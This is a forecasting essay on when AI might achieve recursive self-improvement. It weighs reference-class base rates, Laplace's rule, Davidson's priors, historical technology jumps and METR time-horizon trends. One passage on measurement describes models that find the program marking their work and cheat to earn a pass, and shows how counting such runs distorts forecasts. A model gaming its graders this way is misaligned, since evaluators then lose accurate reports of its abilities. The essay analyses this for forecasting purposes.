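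Routine use of a system can begin before its public announcement. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, the company had already been using the system's scheduling rule in production for over a year. Outsiders who date routine use from public demonstrations would have placed its start in 2025 or later, instead of by the spring of 2024. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders can see practice inside the leading laboratories only through what the laboratories publish, which hides the most advanced work. Public dates may therefore make the path from idea to use look longer than it was, while failures missing from the record make it look shorter.

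The Darwin Gödel Machine had a slower start. Its runs were expensive, and Zhang and colleagues did not use the agents it discovered for real software development. Much of the difference comes from how cheaply and reliably someone can check an improvement. An engineer can find out the same day whether a new kernel gives the right answer in less time. A new training method for language models is harder to judge because it may help a small model and do nothing for a large one. The only conclusive test is a large training run, which is expensive and takes months. Full RSI depends mostly on changes like new training methods, so AlphaEvolve's quick adoption is a poor guide to how soon a laboratory could routinely use training methods that an AI designed for itself.

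## Base rates for the move from theory to results and for sudden jumps

A base rate is how often, or how soon, comparable events have happened in the past. The history of self-improvement ideas has too few cases, and too many debatable dates, to provide one, so forecasters borrow base rates from other fields. The events they treat as comparable form the reference class, and the choice of reference class determines much of the forecast.

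*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses four reference classes to estimate the chance that a year of research would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. This definition is closer to TED-AI than to SAR, but the method still applies.

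| Reference class | What Davidson took from it | Chance of success per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field sets out to build | 11 successes, with a median of 75 years to completion | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten efforts, and less than half a success expected per decade | Below 1/100 |
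| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | The yearly rate at which mathematicians resolve them | About 1/170 |

Even for ambitious technologies alone, the optimistic estimate is six times the conservative one. Davidson considered this class the most relevant, although all its examples come from fields that succeeded. He trusted the conjectures least, even though they had the best data, because resolving a conjecture is not much like building a general intelligence. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300, and called all the arguments behind it fairly weak.

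The choice of reference class is just as open for RSI. Someone who sees AI research assistants as the next software tools after Theano and its successors will pick a class in which improvements arrive every few years and nothing dramatic follows. If they instead expect AI to change how people invent everything else, their class will have perhaps two members. Much of the disagreement at the Georgetown workshop is about which class to use, and more data about AI companies would not settle it.

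### From published science to practical use

Ordinary scientific findings often feed into inventions. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles through citations. A patent that cites an article is one step from science, a patent that cites only such a patent is two steps away, and so on. Ahmadpoor and Jones found that 61% of patents lead back to an article and 80% of cited articles lead forward to a patent, as quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *Beyond Patents*. The typical distance was two to four steps, so most findings that reached a patent did so through other work.

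Ahmadpoor and Jones's distance measures citations rather than years. A European Research Council study of 6,671 projects it funded between 2007 and 2016 is more useful for estimating the delay in years. Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023) reports that papers from the study first appeared in a patent application after an average of 3.7 years, though some took 10 or 12. That average leaves out the 60% of projects that had no such citation. Patent citations are also an imperfect measure, because a patent application usually comes before a working product and some findings are used without a patent.

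Even so, a lag of about 3.7 years helps in judging the claim that decades of theory have become months of results. The year or two between competent code-writing models and self-modifying agents is shorter than that lag, but not drastically shorter.

### How long conjectures stay open

Grand ideas such as Good's need their own reference class, and mathematics provides one with clear dates. AI Impacts, a research group that looks for historical evidence about the future of AI, took conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when mathematicians had posed and resolved them, and updated the list in 2020. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal applied the Kaplan-Meier method to the list so that conjectures still open would count too. The result closely fits an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which she rounds to about 100.

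On an exponential curve, a two-century-old conjecture is as likely to be resolved next year as one posed last year. The yearly chance is 0.59%, or about 1 in 170, which is the source of Davidson's figure. An idea with the same yearly chance would have a 70% chance of still being open after 61 years, so the long wait since Good's paper is no sign that RSI is impossible.

Bergal warns that people may remember old conjectures better if someone solved them, which would make the lags look shorter. She also warns that hard conjectures are more famous, which makes the lags look longer. She doesn't know which effect is larger.

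The curve also describes a period when mathematicians worked largely without AI, which they no longer do. Fortune (2026) reported in July that an AI model had resolved a problem open since 1939, and that the result had passed verification by the next morning. Days later OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by its Astra model, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that many mathematicians described a phase transition in what AI can do in their field. If AI made conjectures ten times as likely to be resolved in any given year, the half-life would shrink to about 12 years and the old list would be a poor guide to new problems.

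A base rate holds only while the conditions behind it last. Using one to forecast RSI is circular, because it assumes that AI has not changed the conditions of research, which is what the two sides dispute.

### Jumps in technology trends

Even if the wait for results is long on average, it can end suddenly, so AI Impacts also studied how often a technology jumps ahead of its own trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years.

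The researchers applied this to 38 trends, from bridge spans to the temperatures at which materials superconduct. They counted 88 jumps of at least ten years, from 63 events. Many were in trends so noisy or sparse that the jump might mean little. Ten events produced a jump of more than a century in a trend clear enough to trust. Nuclear weapons are the most obvious example. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, then jumped to about 4,500 times its power in 1945.

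Of the trends, 32% contained at least one of these large, clear jumps. That figure is too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they expected to jump. Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by looking at 50 technologies chosen more or less at random. He found big discontinuities in between 4 and 12 of them, or 8% to 24%.

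Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the trend fitted to earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against a steady exponential trend, it arrived about 400 years early. But the size of British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and measured against a trend that allows for this, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. Likewise, a new AI model may look like a jump when compared with a straight-line trend but fit an accelerating one.

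The AI Impacts data yield two very different base rates. Large, clear jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, but they supplied 14% of the progress in the average trend. The yearly rate makes jumps seem negligible partly because some trends include long periods in which little happened. AI makes a lot of progress each year, so the share of progress is the better guide for it, though still an upper bound because of how the researchers chose their trends.

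Some evidence suggests that AI itself progresses smoothly. The strength of the best chess programs rose so evenly from 1984 to 2018 that a result four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of trend in image recognition. But AI Impacts' study counts only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, which is too coarse for dating RSI. It would exclude a breakthrough that brought SAR forward by three years, even though that would upset every current forecast.

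Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the rate of progress itself changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, but rose by 5.7 kelvin a year after a new family of materials appeared in 1986. A jump may therefore be the start of a faster trend, which matters more for RSI than the size of the jump. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

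She also found that jumps were more common in incidental features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in measures of what people mainly wanted from it. AI companies put enormous effort into improving the main measures of capability, which is a reason to expect fewer jumps there.

### Fission, gravitational waves and fusion

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, the first clear sign of nuclear fission. Four years later, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran a self-sustaining chain reaction. Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but physicists did not detect one until September 2015. Serious research on fusion power began around 1950, and no commercial power station uses it yet.

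As with self-improving programs, the lag depends on which dates are used. The first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in 1942, came four years after the discovery of fission but nine years after Leo Szilard thought of the idea, when nobody yet knew of an element that would sustain one. Fusion has been slow only as a source of electricity. The United States tested a thermonuclear device in 1952, but more than 70 years later nobody has controlled fusion well enough to run a power station.

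Grace lists four things about nuclear weapons that might explain their suddenness. They used a new physical phenomenon that stores far more energy than chemical bonds. The Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 money, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives before. By the time physicists understood that such weapons were possible, building them was already worth a huge effort. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, and anything less produces almost nothing.

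Her other fast cases also involve thresholds. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about the speed of an ocean liner, but aeroplanes could not cross the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. Their speed improved gradually in the meantime, so when two British airmen crossed without stopping in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone following aeroplane range and speed would have had plenty of warning of this jump, which the record for crossings alone did not provide.

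People disagree about how much of the nuclear jump came from physics alone. In the discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one writer calls it a mistake to credit only the energy of the reaction, because producing enough uranium and plutonium was part of the achievement. Another replies that people who look for such patterns choose the period and the measure that support their story.

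That reply partly undermines any list of common features. Fusion power has a threshold and has had generous funding, but progress is still slow. A better distinction may be what remained to be done after the key discovery. Fermi's reactor was a stack of graphite and uranium at ordinary temperatures, and his team could watch the neutron count rise as they added layers. A fusion plant has to hold a gas hotter than the centre of the Sun, keep it stable and withstand the neutrons, all at once. The first detection of a gravitational wave was not possible until instruments could measure a change in length much smaller than the width of a proton.

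RSI has the investment and, in a sense, the threshold, because the last few per cent of research to be automated matter so much. By Amdahl's law, AI that makes 95% of research instantaneous can speed up the whole at most 20 times, while at 99% the limit is 100 times. RSI lacks the late understanding, because Good described the possibility in 1965. The remaining work will be more like Fermi's on fission if research taste improves along with everything else as models grow, and more like the fusion engineers' if taste needs several separate advances.

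### Laplace's rule and what to put in its place

A forecaster can also do without other technologies and use only the record of failure. The simplest method goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the event has a fixed but unknown chance on each trial, and that beforehand every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *n* trials without a success, the chance of success on the next one is

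1 / (*n* + 2).

Full recursive self-improvement (RSI) did not occur in the 61 years from Good's 1965 paper to 2026, so Laplace's rule of succession gives it a 1/63 chance, or 1.6%, of occurring in the next year. After *n* years without a success, the rule gives a chance of *m* / (*n* + 1 + *m*) of at least one success in the next *m* years, which is 10/72, or 14%, for the next ten.

Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/2 when *n* is zero, so a person using it in 1965 would have put the probability of RSI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. If each month counts as a trial instead of each year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* explains that the rule typically overestimates the probability of events that have never happened because it starts with an even chance on the first trial.

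Changing the unit of time hardly matters after a long run of failures. Counting 732 months instead of 61 years still gives 1.6% for the next twelve months. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction that removes the dependence on the unit, and for an event with no past successes it gives 1/62, almost the same number. The early optimism is the more serious fault, and it still inflates the estimate.

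Davidson's remedy is to choose the first year's chance from reference classes. If that chance is 1/*N*, then in his standard version the chance after *n* failures is

1 / (*N* + *n*).

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. With Davidson's central value of 300 and the same 61 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/361, or 0.28%. His preferred range for *N*, from 100 to 1,000, gives chances from 0.62% down to 0.09%. He calls this a "semi-informative prior" because it uses a little knowledge about how hard such projects are but none about AI progress so far.

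Sixty-one years of failure have lowered this estimate only from 1/300 to 1/361. Anyone who expected the task to take centuries learns little from six decades without success. So "people have been predicting this since the 1960s" is a weak argument against RSI, and a low estimate must rest mainly on how hard the task looked at the start.

Assuming a higher chance of AGI in the first year of research can lead to a lower forecast for later years. In his replies to readers of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson considers someone who gives a 20% chance to AGI being impossible and otherwise uses Laplace's rule, which sets the first-year chance at 1/2. The rule made AGI by 2020 so likely that its absence is strong evidence against the rule, and the probability that AGI is impossible rises to about 92%. If the first-year chance is 1/100 instead, that probability rises only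 to 29%, and the forecast probability of AGI by 2036 is about four times as high.

The starting date is also a choice. Someone could argue that the years before capable language models don't count, because nobody had the means to try. Counting from 2023 leaves three failures, and Laplace's rule gives 1/5 for the next year. Davidson's formula gives 1/303, hardly more than before, because it starts from such a low probability that past failures barely change it.

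### Counting research instead of years

A year in the 1970s, with few researchers and slow computers, was a much smaller attempt at RSI than 2026. Forecasters can instead count trials by effort rather than by year. The table applies Laplace's rule to three ways of counting trials, using round numbers for compute and the growth of research.

| What counts as one trial | Trials so far | Trials in the next year | Chance in the next year |
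|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 61 | 1 | 1.6% |
| A doubling of the compute in the largest training run | 60 | 2 | 3.2% |
| A year of work by one researcher, if the total grows by 11% a year | All work to date | 11% of that total | About 10% |

Every row uses the same record of failure, but the answers vary sixfold. Counting single researcher-years gives the most dramatic answer and is probably the least sensible method, because it assumes that each additional year of work is as likely to succeed as the ones before. In most fields, progress takes more and more people.

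Davidson therefore defines a trial as a 1% increase in all the research done so far. He sets the chance of success on the first trial so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014, gets the same estimate as it would if each calendar year were a trial. The number of AI papers has grown by about 11% a year, so one year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. If trials are counted from 1965, this raises the central estimate for the next year from 0.28% to about 0.55%.

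For compute, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount used to develop a single system. Looking ahead from 2020, Davidson's central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were 4% when he defined trials by calendar years, 8% by research and 15% by compute. His overall estimate was 8%, within a range of 1% to 18%.

The compute estimate depends on forecasts of spending. Davidson considered two, in which the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million or $100 billion. In one of his central cases, moving from the lower figure to the higher raises the chance from 7% to 13%. Companies passed the lower figure long ago, so his framework would now give a higher chance on that basis, though the years without success since 2020 would lower it.

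A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* rejects the approach as useless because research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success could inform estimates for later ones. Davidson's defence is that the trials are a convenience, and that the formula describes a spread of beliefs about how much time, research or compute the task will take in total. Someone can hold such beliefs without thinking of research as a series of dice rolls. He also tested versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements. These make success much less likely in the early decades, but their central estimate for the chance of AGI by 2036 is slightly higher, at 5% to 7% instead of 4%. His defence supports the shape of the forecast, but the chance of success in the first year is still a guess.

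### How much evidence a low base rate demands

A base rate is a starting point for other evidence. Bayes' rule says how to combine them:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. A chance of 1/63 means odds of 1 to 62, so raising the chance of RSI in the next year to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 62. A ratio of 10, which would be impressive in most fields, raises the chance only to 14%.

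| Starting point | Chance beforehand | Ratio needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, next year | 1.6% | 62 |
| Davidson's central value, next year | 0.28% | 360 |
| Laplace's rule with researcher-years, next year | About 10% | 9 |
| Laplace's rule, next ten years | 14% | About 6 |

People who think the present evidence is strong enough can point out how new it is. For most of the 61 years, no AI could write a working program of any size. By 2026, AI was writing most of Anthropic's new code, and METR thought the company's pace had about doubled. Suppose signs like these would almost certainly appear before AI took over research, and have appeared in only two of the 61 years. They would then be about 30 times as common just before the event as in an ordinary year, which would raise its chance from 1.6% to 33%. If they have appeared only in 2026, the chance is about 50%.

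This calculation can mislead because the signs may persist for a long time without the event. Physicists had a working thermonuclear device in 1952, and someone who treated it as the last step before fusion power would have been wrong every year since. If AI spends 20 years as a powerful assistant before it takes over, the average chance of a takeover in each of those years is about 5%, no matter how rare such assistance was before.

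Different signs of RSI also may not be independent evidence. Three independent findings that each favour RSI by 4 to 1 would together favour it by 64 to 1, which is just enough. But coding, mathematics and research speed all improve when language models improve. If the second and third findings add nothing to the first, the ratio stays at 4 to 1 and the chance of RSI reaches 6%.

People probably overrate vivid evidence. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave volunteers short personality sketches and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer. They told some volunteers that the sketches came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. That difference should have changed the odds more than fivefold, but it barely changed the answers. AI forecasters have more expertise than those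 volunteers, but the record of earlier AI forecasters since the 1950s does not suggest that expertise prevents this error.

Published evidence also tends to leave out failures. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes AI's results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Calculating a likelihood ratio requires both the successes and the failures. Solving three famous problems out of ten attempted is much stronger evidence of a model's ability than solving three out of ten thousand, and outsiders usually see only the three. Tao spoke in April, before the summer's most striking results. Those results make the successes harder to dismiss, but they don't show how many attempts failed.

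Davidson's method leaves out evidence about how close AI is to the goal. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems then were nowhere near AGI. As of late 2026, much of the omitted evidence supports a higher figure. A forecast of next year still needs strong evidence to overcome the base rate, while a forecast of within ten years needs much less, enough to overcome odds of about 6 to 1. For dates in between, the forecast depends mostly on how long AI can keep doing most of the work while people still choose the problems, and no reference class here has enough cases to estimate that.

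## Extrapolating capability trends to a threshold

AI's own record of progress offers another way to set a date. A forecaster takes a measure that has been rising steadily and works out when it will reach the level at which AI could do the research. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of capability with several years of data.
2. Fit its growth. If the growth is exponential, a single doubling time describes it.
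3. Choose the level that would mean automated research.
4. Calculate when the trend reaches that level, then repeat with other plausible inputs to get a range of dates.

If the measure now stands at *H*, the required level is *L* and the doubling time is *D*, the wait is

*D* × log₂(*L* / *H*).

An error of a factor of two in *H* or *L* moves the date by one doubling time, usually a few months, but the same error in *D* doubles or halves the whole wait.

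### From 16 hours to a working year

The usual measure is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The AI Futures Project considers it flawed but the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces its rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more.

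We can set the threshold at 2,000 hours, or one working year, because an AI that could carry out a year-long project by itself could plausibly do most of a researcher's job. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 89 days from models released since 2024 and 196 days from the whole series since 2019. Several forecasters use about four months, which is between the two.

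| Required 50% horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait at 89 days each | Wait at four months each | Wait at 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 45 months |
| Three working years | 8.6 | 25 months | 34 months | 55 months |
| Ten working years | 10.3 | 30 months | 41 months | 66 months |

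Counting from March 2026, AI would reach a time horizon of one working year in November 2027, July 2028 or December 2029, depending on the doubling time. If the horizon doubles every four months, a tenfold increase in the required level would delay the date by 13 months. Kokotajlo's cut in the required 80% horizon, from three years to one, moved the date about six months earlier at that rate and would have moved it about ten months earlier at 196 days per doubling.

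These dates are much earlier than METR's original ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, covered 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that METR then expected AI to reach a time horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031. After another year of new models, even the slowest rate in the table gives January 2028, before that range begins.

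### How fast the horizon grows

The doubling time is the most important input, and it depends heavily on which models a forecaster includes. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Infobae, citing Nature, gives about three months for 2024, roughly half of Greenblatt's figure. Only a handful of record-setting models come out each year, so one strong release near the end of a year can greatly change the slope.

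Greenblatt had thought there were good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached little more than two hours that month, and he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but not much faster. A LessWrong commenter on tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, was more pessimistic. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the curve in *AI 2027* projected four hours by the end of the year, and the commenter could not see how any model would close an eightfold gap in time. No model did, but Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only a few months late. A single model's result, whether disappointing or impressive, is poor evidence that the trend has changed.

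METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released the model, the horizon would reach a working year after 5.6 doublings, in May 2028. This is close to the July 2028 date obtained from the older figures and a four-month doubling time. The similar dates make the trend more credible, but METR changed the mix of tasks, so a week on the new tests may not be equivalent to a week on the old ones.

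Extrapolating an exponential trend assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If AI eventually matches people on tasks of any length, its time horizon becomes infinite, but an exponential curve never reaches infinity. Some forecasters therefore expect each doubling to take less time than the last. Others expect each to take longer, because companies cannot keep increasing their spending on training at the recent rate.

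### Which level would mean automated research

Nobody has observed an AI that could run a company without engineers, so no data show what time horizon it would have. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that they don't know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one does. An AI might complete year-long benchmark projects and still fail at work that depends on knowing what colleagues want. An AI with a horizon of only a month might automate a company's coding if managers could divide long projects into month-long pieces.

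The forecasters now also use the speed-up that AI gives software engineers and the revenue of AI companies. They prefer the speed-up because they are less uncertain about how large it would be once AI could replace the engineers. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But all three trends depend on the same few models, and the same people chose the inputs, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies would be.

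A measure that runs from 0% to 100% has a clear upper threshold. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on AI's part in its research. Mowshowitz quotes his result, in which Claude leads the research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. The path to 100% is unclear, though, because the early gains come from the tasks that are easiest to hand over, and by Amdahl's law the last few per cent of the work can limit the overall speed-up.

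### Tests of research taste

Coding tasks barely test research taste, the skill that AI seems to lack most. TasteVal, a benchmark from P-Zero Research, is designed to measure part of it. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) describes the benchmark's eight tasks, which come from everyday AI development and include fine-tuning a model and preparing its training data. P-Zero compared the models with 24 human experts, at least two per task, from firms including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Microsoft Research. It found that the models' "experimental research taste" had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, beating the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt.

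Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cited TasteVal and recent AI results in mathematics in moving the date by which he expects full RSI to be possible from 2028 to 2027. TasteVal is weak evidence of a trend because it has only eight tasks and less than a year of data, which covers at most four doublings. The best model has already passed the human level on TasteVal, but AI companies still need people to direct their research, so passing that level doesn't mean research is automated.

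The most likely explanation is that TasteVal leaves out choosing the problem. It tests how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results after someone else has made that choice. METR's November update included tasks that come closer to testing it. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Doubling a success rate of zero still gives zero, so a doubling time can't predict the first success, which could come with the next model or much later.

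Other researchers have tried to test more directly how well models choose research problems. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, uses 92 comparisons between proposals for AI safety research and asks models which proposal experienced researchers would prefer. *TastyBench* uses citations instead of expert opinion. It measures how fast 200 papers from early 2024 gathered citations and tests whether models can predict which approaches would prove useful. Both tests can be scored automatically, but a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks on *TASTE* whenever it disagreed with them, and citations reflect a topic's popularity as well as the quality of the ideas.

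### How the measurements fail

A set of tests can measure a model's ability only if some of them are too hard for it. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so METR could say little about the limit of its ability. The central estimate was 12 hours, but Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Those two ends are 3.7 doublings apart, so at four months per doubling, dates calculated from them using that model alone would differ by 15 months. METR came to regard any estimate above 16 hours from those tasks as unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long some of them would take a person, because timing people on work that lasts for weeks is slow and expensive.

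Time horizon estimates also depend on how the evaluator treats cheating. A model may find the program that marks its work and produce whatever earns a pass. The evaluator can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or discard it. In an invented example, a model attempts 20 tasks of about 16 hours each, solving eight honestly, cheating on four and failing eight. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if they are discarded and 60% if they count as successes. With a success curve as steep as GPT-5's, the corresponding time horizons are about 10, 16 and 26 hours. The choice among these rules alone would then move a forecast by nearly six months. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, it would also distort the doubling time.

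The choice of a 50% success rate matters more. METR's curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. On the same curve its 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds. A company that wants to leave AI unsupervised needs something closer to 99% than to 50%, at least for work in which mistakes are costly and hard to notice. Where a computer can check the answer cheaply, 50% may be enough, because the AI can simply try again.

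METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of the differences: a computer can score every task, no other AI agents are involved, few tasks require a model to use a limited resource efficiently, and few penalize a single mistake. Witkin also objects that METR timed too few people and recruited them from among its own contacts. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

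That objection is too strong for forecasting. If METR's human testers were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every model's time horizon would be measured as twice its true length, but the doubling time would be unchanged and the forecast date would move by only about four months. The objection is stronger if the bias grows with task length. Someone new to a project may take twice as long as an expert on a ten-minute job and ten times as long on a job that takes weeks, which would make the horizon appear to grow faster than it does.

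METR has tried a measure based on money instead of time, the "expenditure horizon". This is the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement, and below it the AI is the cheaper choice. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the public contest to train a small language model quickly, in which Recursive's system later set a record. People needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 would pay for 22 hours of human work. That is close to the best time horizons of the period, though METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

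### Horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google

The most serious challenge to these extrapolations uses data from inside AI companies. The technology writer Ramez Naam set it out on 21 November 2026 in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, which compares benchmark results with performance on real work. For the benchmarks, he used a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, which let him convert a new model's index score into an expected horizon. For real work, he used OpenAI's and Google's figures on how often AI succeeds at their own staff's tasks, grouped by how long a person would need.

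Naam found horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI at 80% success. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the AI's tools. The benchmark-based estimates were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario's figure was more than 100 times too high. Naam also found that OpenAI's real horizon had grown far more slowly between June and October than it would have under either the scenario or METR's trend, so the gap was widening.

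OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) broadly supports him on the size of the gap. It reports success rates for two lengths of task, and drawing a METR-style curve through them gives approximate time horizons. The calculation below treats tasks as lasting 2.8 hours in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one, the geometric mean of the ends of each group's range.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
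|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October result at 80% happens to equal Naam's, although this calculation doesn't adjust for faulty tasks. At 50% success the horizon is 2.2 hours, about an eighteenth of the working week that GPT-6 Astra reportedly reaches on METR's new tests. Tasks inside OpenAI are much harder for AI than benchmark tasks of the same nominal length.

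The growth rates are less conclusive. At 50% success, OpenAI's real horizon doubled about every five months, only a little slower than the benchmark trend. At 80% it hardly grew, but both published success rates are below 50%, so the 80% horizon depends on extending the curve well beyond the data. The October rates were 46% and 35%. If they had been 45% and 36%, the 80% horizon would be 9 minutes, and with 47% and 34% it would be 25 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 1.9 and 2.4 hours. Naam's 80% figures are more trustworthy because he had a fuller monthly series, but he still measured growth over only four months.

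Impossible tasks affect the 80% horizon especially strongly. Suppose 15% of the tasks researchers give an AI are impossible because the instructions are wrong or a tool is broken. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the AI must complete 94% of the feasible ones. On METR's curve, the 94% horizon is twice as many doublings below the 50% horizon as the 80% horizon is. Naam corrected for this and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But any correction is partly a guess, because someone has to decide which failures were the AI's fault.

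*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have given agents a different mix of work as the models improved. If researchers handed over harder tasks, the success rates understate the models' progress, and if they learned to pick tasks that suit AI, the rates overstate it. The article also reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By Naam's rule of thumb, the 80% horizon should then double every 3.7 months, about five times as fast as in the table. Either the rule fails for real work or the changing mix of tasks hides much of the progress.

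Task length is a crude guide to difficulty here. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the rate was 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A person can spend four hours watching a training run without needing much skill. The figures also cover only work that people chose to delegate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that high-level planning remained rare among the agents' tasks up to August, so a horizon based on these data is weak evidence of how well agents can choose what to study.

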